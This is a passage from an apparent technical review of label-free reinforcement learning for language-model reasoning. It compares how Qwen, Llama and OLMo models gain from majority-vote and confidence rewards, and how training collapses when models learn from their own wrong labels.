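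The division disappears on AMC. DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to reason at length, removed 40% of its AMC errors, compared with 27% for Qwen3-8B and 33% for Qwen2.5-7B. A Llama model can evidently match Qwen models by this measure when it starts from 81.6%. (It also had room for about 32,000 tokens per response, while most models had about 3,000.)

Zuo and colleagues also claim that the method works better on larger models because their majority votes are more accurate. They compare Qwen2.5-Math at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 at 7 and 32 billion. In both pairs, the larger model ended with the higher score. It also gained more in three of the four comparisons. The exception was MATH-500, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 40.3 points and the 7B model gained 36.7.

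The second pair is weaker evidence than it looks, because Qwen2.5-32B started below Qwen2.5-7B on both benchmarks and finished less than three points above it. The 3-billion-parameter Llama instruct model gained more than the 8-billion-parameter one on both benchmarks, although the two models come from different releases. The results support the claim about final scores better than the claim about gains.

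Zuo and colleagues ran two further checks, both only on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In one, training on MATH-500 with majority-vote rewards came close to training on the same problems with gold labels. In the other, a model trained on one benchmark also improved on the others. It's therefore unclear whether the Llama model's 15-point gain is most of what gold labels could have achieved, or whether it would carry over to new problems. Shao and colleagues trained on a separate set, and their result suggests that at least some of the gain carries over.

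### When another group repeated the training

Shao and colleagues also ran the method of Zuo and colleagues on their own ten models, with the original settings and the published code. The Qwen models improved strongly, but models from other families often gained nothing. Shao and colleagues say this pattern holds "with few exceptions". They plot the results as curves over 100 steps but don't list the final scores.

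The two sets of results conflict less than these summaries suggest. Of the six non-Qwen models in the repeat, Zuo and colleagues reported results for only two, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The other four are Llama base models and OLMo models. If the two Llama instruct models are among the exceptions, both groups could be right.

The three experiments also differ in several other ways.

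| | Majority vote, Shao and colleagues | Original, Zuo and colleagues | Repeat, Shao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | DeepScaleR | Test problems | Test problems |
| Labels | Offline | Online | Online |
| Non-Qwen models | Base and instruct | Instruct or further trained | Base and instruct |
| Length of training | 300 steps | 10 episodes on MATH-500, 30 on AMC | 100 steps |
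| MATH-500 score | One response per problem | Average of 16 responses | One response per problem |

Differences in the training problems and the timing of the labels could explain why Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 15.1 points in one experiment and about 7 in the other. Shao and colleagues cite both differences as reasons not to compare such results directly. Neither can explain why the repeat disagrees with the original, because the original and the repeat both trained on test problems with online labels.

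The training settings are a more likely cause. Zuo and colleagues found that a poor choice of batch size or temperature, which controls how random the sampled responses are, made runs fail on AIME 2024. They used a temperature of 1.0 for Qwen2.5-Math and for models trained to reason at length, and 0.6 for the rest. Shao and colleagues say only that they kept the original settings, and they lacked the computing power to tune them for each new model. Settings tuned on some models may have put the others at a disadvantage. Neither team tested this by tuning the settings for each family.

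Measured accuracy also depends on prompting and scoring. Before any training, Shao and colleagues measured Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 36.8% on MATH-500, while Zuo and colleagues measured it at 48.6%. The model's best gain, 7.4 points, would have raised the lower score to only 44.2%, still below the untrained score from Zuo and colleagues. The two groups' untrained scores differed by 7 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 19 for Qwen2.5-7B, but by less than 4 for each of the two Qwen2.5-Math models.

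The choice of prompt could account for much of this. Shao and colleagues used the developer's own system prompt for Qwen2.5-Math and none for the other models. They found that the prompt alone could raise the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 68.8%. The number of responses per problem is a less likely cause. Averaging 16 responses makes a score less noisy but doesn't raise the expected score, and the standard error of a single pass through 500 problems is only about two points. Neither group reports evaluating the same trained models with both groups' prompts and scoring programs, which would test these explanations directly.

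### Confidence rewards

There is much less evidence on how confidence rewards compare across families. None of the five rewards that Shao and colleagues tested measured confidence. They list three papers on such methods among those that drew their conclusions mainly from Qwen2.5-Math-7B: Zhao and colleagues on self-certainty, Prabhudesai and colleagues on maximising confidence, and Gao and colleagues on minimising entropy. Their advice to test on other families applies to all three.

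The majority-vote results can't directly replace the missing comparison, because a confidence reward depends on the whole text of a response, so a family's typical wording and layout affect it too. Rising confidence also doesn't by itself show that a model is improving. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, yet they lowered the entropy of Qwen, Llama and OLMo models.

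### What changes along with the family

Zuo and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had almost the same initial accuracy on MATH-500, but their gains differed by more than 20 points. The Qwen model is a mathematical base model, the Llama model is a general instruct model, and the researchers sampled them at different temperatures. The gap could come from the pretraining data, the instruction training, the temperature or a combination of these.

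The two models may also have differed in label accuracy, if the Qwen model's wrong answers were more scattered. A base model may also lose points because it rambles or gives its answer in the wrong format, and training can quickly fix both problems.

Comparing checkpoints, or saved copies, of one model avoids some of these problems. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its development. The checkpoints have the same design and size, and differ only in the amount and kind of text they had learned from. Most of the early text came from the web, and a later stage called *mid-training* added a curated mixture of higher-quality and task-focused data.

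Two of these checkpoints both scored 3.5% on a set of synthetic arithmetic problems. After identical training with the gold reward, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%. So two models with the same developer, design, size and initial accuracy can respond very differently to the same reward.

The effect of random rewards also depended on the training stage. It was weak throughout pretraining, and random rewards could produce large gains only from the start of mid-training onward. Since the problems were synthetic, memorised test questions can't fully explain those gains.

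Mao and colleagues then separated the model being trained from the model that generates the responses. They collected responses from two checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from early in mid-training, and assigned the responses random rewards. They trained both checkpoints on the same responses and rewards, with 16 runs for each combination of trained checkpoint and response source.

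| Responses written by | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late pretraining | Late pretraining | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Late pretraining | Early mid-training | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Early mid-training | Late pretraining | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from both sets of responses. One existing explanation for gains from random rewards is that a more accurate model writes fewer wrong responses that could be rewarded by chance. That can't explain this difference, because both checkpoints were trained on the same responses with the same rewards. It may still explain why both did better with the responses from mid-training. Unlike the pair at 3.5%, these two checkpoints also differed in initial accuracy, with the later one starting higher.

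The results varied widely between runs, so comparisons based on a few runs are risky. The later checkpoint reached 80% in one run on the earlier checkpoint's responses, but its average gain across all such runs was only 4.5 points.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the problems with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. One OLMo-2 checkpoint rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs with random rewards. When they also removed the instruction, the checkpoint stayed near its starting score. They report the same pattern for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, although Shao and colleagues had found that spurious rewards almost always fail outside Qwen. The two studies used different tasks and measures, and Mao and colleagues emphasise the best of many runs. Still, the lack of a gain in one or two runs is weak evidence that a family can't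 benefit.

Mao and colleagues used gold and random rewards, not majority votes. To test label-free training in an equivalent way, researchers could choose checkpoints whose majority answers are equally accurate, train each on its own majority answers, and see whether their results still diverge.

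## When training collapses in different models

Label-free training often raises a model's score for a while and then lowers it, and models differ in how soon the decline begins. A model's final score therefore depends on when training stopped. Scores tracked over a long run show this better than scores taken only before and after training.

### From gain to collapse in one model

He and colleagues tracked Qwen3-1.7B-Base throughout training on the roughly 17,000 problems of DAPO-17k. Each step covered 64 problems with eight responses each, so one pass through the problems (an *epoch*) took about 270 steps. They trained one copy on the majority-vote reward with online labels and another on the gold reward.

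At first, the copy trained without correct answers matched or outperformed the copy trained with them on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. Later, its majority-vote reward kept rising, but its reward accuracy and benchmark scores fell. Its responses agreed with one another more often, and increasingly on wrong answers.

He and colleagues then varied four settings for each of five label-free rewards, and nearly every run eventually got worse. Even a run that combined all the stabilising settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four epochs, so they suspect a fundamental limit rather than an engineering problem. Self-certainty was a partial exception, since training with it neither collapsed nor helped much regardless of how many responses they sampled per problem, although those runs lasted only one epoch.

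The sharpening theorem predicts that accuracy on the training problems rises to the model's prior accuracy and stays there, so it doesn't predict the fall on its own. Accuracy can fall only if training overturns correct majority answers.

He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems from MATH-500, rewarding responses whose tokens it found probable. On 22 of the problems, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong through 100 epochs. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

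### Small training sets

Whether training collapsed also depended on the number of training problems. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the majority-vote reward on random subsets of DAPO-17k, ranging from 32 to 16,384 problems. Each run lasted 600 steps, with 32 problems per step. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. Repeat runs with three random seeds confirmed this for 32 and 512 problems.

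Repetition can't be the cause of the collapse. The model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and only about once in the largest.

He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set changes the model only locally. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the model's KL divergence from its untrained version was 0.057, about half the divergence after training on 512 problems. Another, simpler reason may be that training nearly stops once the model's answers to each of the 32 problems are unanimous, because unanimous groups produce no updates. A large set continues to include problems on which the model's answers differ.

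Test-time training showed the same pattern. When trained on 40 AMC problems, the model improved on both AMC and AIME 2024 and kept its gains over 600 steps, but when trained on DAPO-17k, its performance rose and then fell as before. This helps explain why Zuo and colleagues could report gains on every model they trained. They did use MATH-500, which is about as large as the smallest set that caused a collapse here, but they trained on it for only ten episodes.

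### Settings that hasten or delay collapse

Collapse came sooner when He and colleagues drew more responses per problem. Qwen3-1.7B-Base collapsed within 180 steps with 32 responses and within 220 with 16, but lasted the whole epoch with eight or four. This is surprising, since more votes give a better estimate of the model's most common answer. They argue that more votes also strengthen the majority signal, so training reinforces it faster. Larger groups also keep producing updates for longer because they are less often unanimous. When one answer has a 97% share, groups of 32 are unanimous about half as often as groups of eight.

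The number of updates per step had the largest effect. GRPO can use all 64 problems in one update or split them into *mini-batches* and update on each in turn. Later mini-batches use responses from a slightly older version of the model. Training was most stable with a single update, and mini-batches of one problem led to collapse within 20 steps. A penalty for drifting from the starting model delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. A higher sampling temperature also delayed it but lowered the peak accuracy.

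The results of He and colleagues suggest that training settings change how long each model lasts before collapsing, but that the order in which models collapse mostly stays the same. Changing only the settings moved one model's collapse from under 20 steps to about 1,000. This doesn't support the claim in their abstract that the model's prior determines when collapse comes, "rather than engineering choices".

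### Eleven Qwen and Llama models

To compare models, He and colleagues trained six Qwen and five Llama models on DAPO-17k with the majority-vote reward. In the table, "fine-tuned" means the developer trained the model on worked examples after pretraining.

| Model | Training stage | Result within about one epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Base | Reward accuracy near zero by step 200 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Instruct | Responses unanimous by step 180 |
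| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Base, extra mathematics | Majority-vote reward stayed between 0.3 and 0.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Fine-tuned | Reward accuracy stayed above 0.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Base | Stable for much longer than Qwen3-4B-Base |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Base | Less stable than Qwen3-1.7B-Base |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | Collapsed by step 40 |
| OctoThinker-8B (Llama) | Base, extra mathematics | Collapsed after the plain base model |
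| OctoThinker-3B (Llama) | Base, extra mathematics | Lasted about 40 steps longer than the 8B version |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT | Fine-tuned | Improved at first, then collapsed |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruct | Last of the 8B Llama models to collapse |

He et al. conclude that Qwen models are fundamentally more stable. Their best evidence is a separate experiment with base models of similar size, in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at step 40 and Qwen2.5-7B at step 245.

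Training stage mattered at least as much within the Qwen family. Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which is the same size, did not. DeepSeek had fine-tuned it on 800,000 reasoning samples, so its stability may come more from DeepSeek's data than from Qwen's. DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, which improved in the test-time runs of Zuo and colleagues, would be the natural comparison, but it isn't among the eleven models. Further training didn't always help, since the instruct version of Qwen2.5-1.5B reached full agreement about as early as the base model.

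The accuracy of the majority answers used as labels also differed between the families. In He and colleagues' charts, it stays below 15% for all four 8B Llama models and reaches about 60% for the best Qwen model. The comparison therefore supports a difference between these particular Qwen and Llama models, but it can't show that the difference would remain if their labels were equally accurate.

He and colleagues also conclude from the Qwen3 and OctoThinker pairs that smaller models last longer before collapsing. But in their separate experiment, Qwen2.5-7B outlasted Qwen2.5-1.5B, and Qwen3-8B-Base outlasted Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Size has no consistent effect in these results, so they neither confirm nor refute Zuo and colleagues' claim that larger models benefit more.

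### The Model Collapse Step

That separate experiment measured each model's *Model Collapse Step*, the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. He and colleagues propose it as a way to predict, with little compute, how much a model would gain from training with the gold reward.

Reward accuracy can fall below 1% because a unanimous wrong answer to a problem makes every reward for that problem wrong. For the average over many problems to fall that low, the model must give unanimous wrong answers to nearly all of them. If it still gave a unanimous correct answer to one problem in ten, reward accuracy would be at least 10%. The Model Collapse Step therefore marks the end of a collapse, and accuracy may have started falling much earlier.

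He and colleagues measured it for seven base models, first with their default settings and then with faster settings that used mini-batches of one problem. They list the values for the faster settings without naming the models, so the table matches values to models using the order in their chart. The last two columns show the gain on AIME 2024 from one epoch of training with the gold reward and the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 before training, both in percentage points.

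| Model | Collapse step, default | Collapse step, fast | Gold-reward gain | pass@256 − pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 34 | 22 | +0.4 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 14 | +1.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 160 | 19 | +4.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 221 | 112 | +4.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 245 | 128 | +6.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 280 | 172 | +7.1 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 383 | 195 | +17.1 | 56.7 |

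Models that trained longer before collapsing gained more from the gold reward. This gain has a correlation of 0.91 with the default collapse step and 0.81 with the pass@k difference, which He and colleagues consider a less reliable predictor.

Assuming about 7,000 tokens per response, the fast runs needed 1.19 billion generated tokens for all seven models, while one epoch with the gold reward needed 6.66 billion, 5.6 times as many. But the fast collapse step has a correlation of only 0.84 with the gold-reward gain, hardly better than that of the pass@k difference. The default runs would save only about a quarter of the tokens by the same calculation. Another advantage of the collapse step over pass@k is that it needs no correct answers.

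Seven models are too few to establish much, especially when five come from one family. Under the usual assumptions, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.91 is about 0.5 to 0.99. OLMo-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gained almost nothing on AIME 2024, so both measures may mainly separate models that can solve some competition problems from those that can't. Initial accuracy might predict the gains just as well, but it isn't one of the three indicators that He and colleagues compared.

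The figures for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also raise doubts. With the fast settings, it collapsed as early as the Llama and OLMo models, so being a Qwen model did not delay its collapse. With the default settings, it collapsed at step 160, yet its majority-vote reward never rose above 0.6 in the comparison of eleven models. These results are hard to reconcile because reward accuracy normally falls below 1% only when a model's answers are almost unanimous and wrong. Qwen3-1.7B-Base shows a similar discrepancy: it collapsed within 20 steps in the tuning experiments with mini-batches of one problem, but its collapse step with the fast settings is 172. He and colleagues may have defined collapse more loosely in the tuning experiments.

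### Base and instruct models with confidence rewards

A model may stop improving long before its Model Collapse Step. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models with confidence rewards (self-certainty and two entropy rewards, but not majority voting) and measured accuracy every 20 steps. They are a different group from the one behind *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*. The models trained on 7,500 MATH problems, with 128 problems per step and eight responses to each. The table shows the percent accuracy on MATH-500 of the models trained with self-certainty.

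| Model | Step 0 | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 53.4 | 49.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7 | 62.1 | 57.1 | 56.3 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 51.8 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.0 |

Qwen2.5-3B improved for 20 steps and then fell below its starting score, while its instruct version got worse from the start. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B kept improving, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its strong knowledge of mathematics. The choice of reward also affected the results. With the token-level entropy reward, Qwen3-4B rose to 79.8% at step 60.

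Zhang and colleagues conclude that confidence rewards help base models and do little for instruct models. They count Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B as base models, but these two models started at 26.9% and 50.0% on AIME 2025, whereas the Qwen3-1.7B-Base used by He and colleagues scored only a few percent. The two models were probably the versions with further training. If so, Zhang and colleagues directly compare base and instruct models in only one pair.

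Zhang and colleagues traced Qwen2.5-3B's early gain to formatting. At the start of training, 291 of its MATH-500 answers were right, but 31 of those were in the wrong format, so only 260 counted. At step 20, 289 were right and 288 counted.

By step 40, the number of right answers had fallen to 261. (Zhang and colleagues give it as 235, but by their own breakdown that is the number of wrong answers.)

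Their explanation is that training first corrects underconfidence and then causes overconfidence. In one example, Qwen3-1.7B found the right answer, 9/256, but kept checking it until it reached the length limit. After 40 steps with the token-level entropy reward, it finished the same problem properly. After 80 steps, it added up coefficients wrongly in another problem and gave the result without checking. Words such as "but", "wait" and "maybe" became rarer during training, and in Qwen2.5-3B their frequency fell by more than half.

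Zhang and colleagues think a model's initial entropy determines whether it can improve. To test this, they blended the parameters of a base model with those of its instruct version and trained the blends with self-certainty. Blends with up to 15% of the instruct model started with higher entropy and improved substantially. The 20% blend and the pure instruct model started with lower entropy and barely improved. But blending probably also changes how well a model follows the required format, so entropy may not be the cause.

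He and colleagues object that base models collapse sooner than fine-tuned ones, even though they start with higher entropy. Both findings could be true, since a base model may have more to gain in the first 20 steps and still collapse earlier.

### Collapse on programming tasks

The most stable of the eleven models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, collapsed in another study. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained it on 6,753 programming problems with four confidence rewards. For comparison, they used GRPO with a gold reward, computed by running each program against test cases. They left out majority voting because two correct programs can look quite different, which makes it hard to count them automatically as the same answer.

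On version 5 of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the model reached 15.4% at step 100 with the gold reward. The token-level entropy reward did better early on, peaking at 16.6% at step 30, but results for all four confidence rewards then levelled off or got worse. Self-certainty did worst, at 9.3% by step 200.

The responses also became shorter, falling from an average of about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100, compared with about 5,300 under the gold reward. All four rewards are averages over tokens, so they don't favour short responses directly. But long reasoning contains many points where the next word is uncertain, and leaving those out raises the average. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports that training on self-certainty alone reduced responses to templates of about 100 tokens, whatever the problem.

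He and colleagues found that entropy rewards made Qwen3-1.7B-Base pad its math responses with repetition. The same type of reward can therefore fail differently depending on the model and task.

Jin and colleagues also trained the model on just 279 LiveCodeBench problems. The small training set delayed the collapse in response length until around step 70, but accuracy still fell from 16% to 10% with self-certainty as the reward. The runs in which He and colleagues found this model stable used a different task, reward and number of responses per problem. The two studies therefore show that the model's stability depends on how it is trained, but not which of these differences caused the collapse.

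Finally, Jin and colleagues tested whether the gold reward could repair the damage. They took copies of the model from different points of the self-certainty run and trained each for 40 more steps with the gold reward. The copy from step 50 reached 15.1%, about the same as a model trained on the gold reward from the start. The copies from steps 80 and 105 reached only 12.5% and 12.0%.

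## Problems the model mostly gets wrong

Wrong labels are a likely cause of collapse in label-free training, because a model's responses agree more and more on wrong answers as the collapse proceeds. If wrong labels are the cause, training should help least on the hardest problems, and removing those labels should prevent the collapse. Both predictions hold in most experiments. But in records of individual problems, models also start failing problems they had mostly answered correctly, and sometimes start answering one problem correctly after training on wrong answers to another.

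### Gains by difficulty level

Zuo and colleagues used the majority-vote reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, from level 1 (the easiest) to level 5. They compared the model's accuracy on each level before and after training on it.

| Level | Accuracy, before → after | Gain | Share of errors removed | Average response in tokens, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
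| 1 | 25.9 → 71.2 | +45.4 | 61% | 2,339 → 624 |
| 2 | 33.0 → 76.2 | +43.2 | 64% | 2,125 → 614 |
| 3 | 36.3 → 76.3 | +40.0 | 63% | 2,121 → 672 |
| 4 | 32.5 → 58.7 | +26.2 | 39% | 1,775 → 784 |
| 5 | 22.3 → 39.2 | +16.8 | 22% | 1,751 → 985 |

Zuo and colleagues conclude that the model lacks the prior knowledge to learn from the harder problems, which is one of two reasons they give for their method's failures. The other is poorly chosen training settings, which left entropy high throughout their failed runs on AIME 2024, so those models never settled on any answers, right or wrong. They add that the method has no way to filter out problems that are too hard or start with easier ones.

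Initial accuracy can't explain the trend in the table. Levels 1 and 5 started less than four points apart, but the gain on level 1 was almost three times as large. The untrained model failed on most attempts at even the easiest problems, and its responses to them averaged 2,339 tokens against a limit of 3,072. Many of these failures were probably responses that rambled or never reached a final answer. Such failures don't produce a common wrong answer, so the majority answer could be right on most level 1 problems even though only a quarter of the responses were. On level 5, more of the failures may have been real mistakes.

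Label accuracy for each level would test this explanation, but Zuo and colleagues don't report it. They also don't report gold-reward runs for each level, so we can't rule out that the hardest problems are hard to learn from with any reward.

Training on all the levels together seems to have helped. The same model reached 73.0% when trained on all 500 problems. The five models trained on one level each can't average more than 66.4% over the whole set, even if levels 1 to 4 all matched the best result in the table, because 134 of the problems are at level 5. The two experiments may have differed in scoring or in the number of updates, but the gap suggests that training on easier problems also improves the model on harder ones.

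### Low starting scores on AIME and GPQA

On AIME 2024, most of the twelve models that Zuo and colleagues trained started below 10%.

| Model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.8 | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Oat-Zero | 0.8 | 3.3 | +2.5 |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 1.3 | 3.3 | +2.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 1.9 | 2.5 | +0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 | 10.0 | +5.4 |
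| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 6.0 | 13.3 | +7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 | 15.8 | +8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 | 23.3 | +15.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 | 24.0 | +16.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 | 40.2 | +27.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, without long reasoning | 26.9 | 46.7 | +19.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 51.7 | 69.2 | +17.5 |

Here, unlike on MATH-500, models that started with higher accuracy mostly gained more, at least up to Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The four models that started below 2% gained at most 2.5 points. Mistral-Nemo's initial 0.8% corresponds to four correct responses out of 480, and after training it got none right. Sorting the models by initial accuracy also nearly sorts them by family, with the Qwen models in the lower half of the table. But the two Llama instruct models gained almost as much as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which started only slightly higher.

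The final scores also show signs of sharpening. Seven of the twelve equal a whole number of problems out of 30 (0, 3.3% twice, 10.0%, 13.3%, 23.3% and 46.7%), but none of the initial scores does. A model gets such a score if it solves each problem either on every attempt or on none, which is how training should end according to the theory.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% despite its low initial accuracy, which is still largely consistent with the claim that training helps only where the majority is usually right. Before training, its majority answers were already right on 37% of the problems, almost three times the accuracy of a single response. Sharpening alone could therefore have raised its accuracy to about 37%, and it finished only about one problem above that.

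On GPQA, a set of science questions with four options each, the same model started at 29.1%, more than twice its AIME score, and fell to 27.7%. The drop is about three questions out of 198, so it may be noise. The starting score was close to the 25% expected from guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, which a model will hardly ever guess correctly, so the 12.9% there reflects a real ability to solve some of the problems.

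### Removing the wrong labels

These comparisons change the problems along with the labels. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, kept the problems the same and removed the wrong labels. (They are a different group from the one that studied how reliably a small sample identifies a model's most common answer.)

They trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on DAPO-17k for two epochs. One run of each model used the gold reward and another used the majority-vote reward. A third run also used the majority vote, but a program checked each label against the correct answer and gave the problem zero weight if the label was wrong.

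The ordinary majority-vote runs improved and then quickly got worse, while the runs without wrong labels stayed stable. In the ordinary runs, label accuracy began falling before benchmark scores dropped sharply. Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse to the feedback loop between the model and its own labels. They saw the same pattern in Phi4-mini-instruct, a Microsoft model, and in a second experiment on logic puzzles.

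Filtering out wrong labels helps diagnose the problem, but it requires the answer key, so it can't solve the problem in label-free training. A correct majority-vote label gives the same reward as the gold label, so the third run was equivalent to gold-reward training on the problems the model's majority currently got right. This makes its stability less surprising. But those models were still learning from answers they already favoured and didn't collapse, so collapse in these runs required wrong labels. Because the filter removed all the wrong labels at once, the experiment can't show whether all of them do harm or only certain kinds.

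The puzzle results also show that some rewards can work even on very hard problems. In knights-and-knaves puzzles, the solver works out who is lying from what each person says. The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on these puzzles and on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Test | Before training | Majority vote | Gold reward | Majority vote's share of the gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
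| Mathematics | 14.9 | 23.2 | 26.7 | 70% |
| Knights and knaves | 0.8 | 3.6 | 20.9 | 14% |

The model solved almost none of the puzzles before training and a fifth of them after training with the gold reward. Its rare correct responses were enough to learn from when the reward identified them. The majority vote mostly failed to identify them, and training with it produced only a small part of the gain.

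### Which wrong labels do the most harm

Wang and colleagues also measured how far each wrong label distorts the training signal. They call their measure the Corrective Advantage Gap:

$$s_i = \lVert A_i - \tilde{A}_i \rVert_2$$

Here $A_i$ is the list of advantages that the responses to problem *i* get under the gold reward, and $\tilde{A}_i$ is the list they get under the majority vote. The gap is the ordinary distance between the two lists, which is zero when the majority-vote label is correct.

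In the earlier example, five of the eight responses end in 12, two in 15 and one in 9. With advantages divided by the standard deviation, the gap is 0 if 12 is correct, 2.83 if the correct answer is 20, which no response found, and 5.28 if it is 15. The largest possible gap for eight responses is 5.66. By this measure, a wrong label does more harm when some responses are correct, because training then makes the correct answer less likely when the gold reward would have made it more likely.

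To test the measure, Wang and colleagues replaced a limited number of wrong labels with correct ones. Correcting the labels with the largest gaps improved the models most. When they chose which labels to correct at random, or by how uncertain the model was, training still collapsed. Every method corrected only wrong labels, so the difference came from which ones it corrected.

The main experiment used correct answers for 20% of the problems and majority labels for the rest. When the 20% was chosen at random, the correct answers made almost no difference. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 32.2%, compared with 32.0% when it trained on majority labels alone, and the 8-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than it did with majority labels alone. Models trained on only the 20% with correct answers did better than models that also trained on the remaining problems with their own majority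 labels.

The model's labels were useful when Wang and colleagues kept only those that seemed most reliable. Their method trains small classifiers to predict which labels are correct from features of the responses, such as their length and how the answers are distributed. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it kept the 25% of majority labels that looked most reliable, requested correct answers for another 20% of the problems and discarded the rest. The trained model averaged 43.6%, compared with 36.5% for majority voting alone and 44.6% with correct answers for every problem. Leaving out the retained majority labels lowered the results for all the models.

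### Labels from other models

Another way to get better labels is to use other models' answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) used the most common answer among several independently trained models as the label to train the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter instruct versions of Qwen2.5. Both gained most of what they would have gained from correct labels.

However, this was rejection-sampling fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. The model writes many responses, a program keeps those that match the label, and the model then learns to imitate them. No response gets a negative advantage, so a wrong label can't directly make a correct response less likely, whereas in GRPO it can. The labels also come from outside the model, so this tests label quality, not label-free reinforcement learning.

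Liu attributes the better labels to different models making different mistakes. He measured the correlation between errors, which is high if two responses tend to fail on the same problems. It averaged 0.68 for repeated samples from one model, 0.52 for different Qwen models and 0.47 for models from different families. On AIME 2024, a majority vote among 32 samples from the large model Qwen3-235B was right on 43.3% of the problems, while a vote among four different models with one response each was right on 70.0%.

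Some of that difference could come from stronger models in the group. Liu found that, at equal average accuracy, voting among different models still scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher on AIME 2024 than voting among repeated samples. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, the difference ranged from −0.8 to +3.6 points. The AIME sets are small, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

The four models rarely all made the same mistake in mathematics. On OlympiadBench, their vote was wrong on 27% of the problems, but all four gave the same wrong answer on only 4%. Many wrong majorities in mathematics may therefore be specific to one model, at least among models this large, and another model's answers could help correct them. They agreed on a wrong answer more often on MMLU-Pro (14% of questions), where each question has ten options and wrong answers are more likely to coincide.

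### What happens to each problem

Whole-benchmark scores can't show whether training corrects wrong answers or only makes right ones more consistent. In the single-problem runs of He and colleagues, the model's preferred answer (the one it reaches by always choosing the most probable next token) changed between right and wrong on only three of 25 problems. The response with the highest reward largely determined the direction of the change. On the two problems that went from wrong to right, that response was usually correct from early on. On the problem that went from right to wrong, it alternated between right and wrong. Even in these three cases, therefore, training moved the model towards answers that already earned high reward.

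Those runs kept the problems apart. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, instead tracked every problem while a model trained on a whole benchmark with the majority-vote reward. For each problem, they compared the share of correct responses at the first three checkpoints with the share at the last five, and sorted the problems into groups:

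- *Stayed right* problems went from at least 70% correct responses to at least 60%.
- *Learned* problems went from under 15% to at least 50%.
- *Degraded* problems started at 50% or more and lost over 20 points. A marginal group started between 15% and 70% and lost over 15 points.
- *Always wrong* problems started under 15% and stayed under 50%.

The table gives MATH-500 results as the number of problems out of 500. The degraded column includes the marginal group for the first two models, but not for Qwen3-4B.

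| Model | Stayed right | Learned | Degraded | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 14 | 1 | 301 | 182 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 315 | 3 | 79 | 101 |
| Qwen3-4B | 372 | 2 | 4 | not given |

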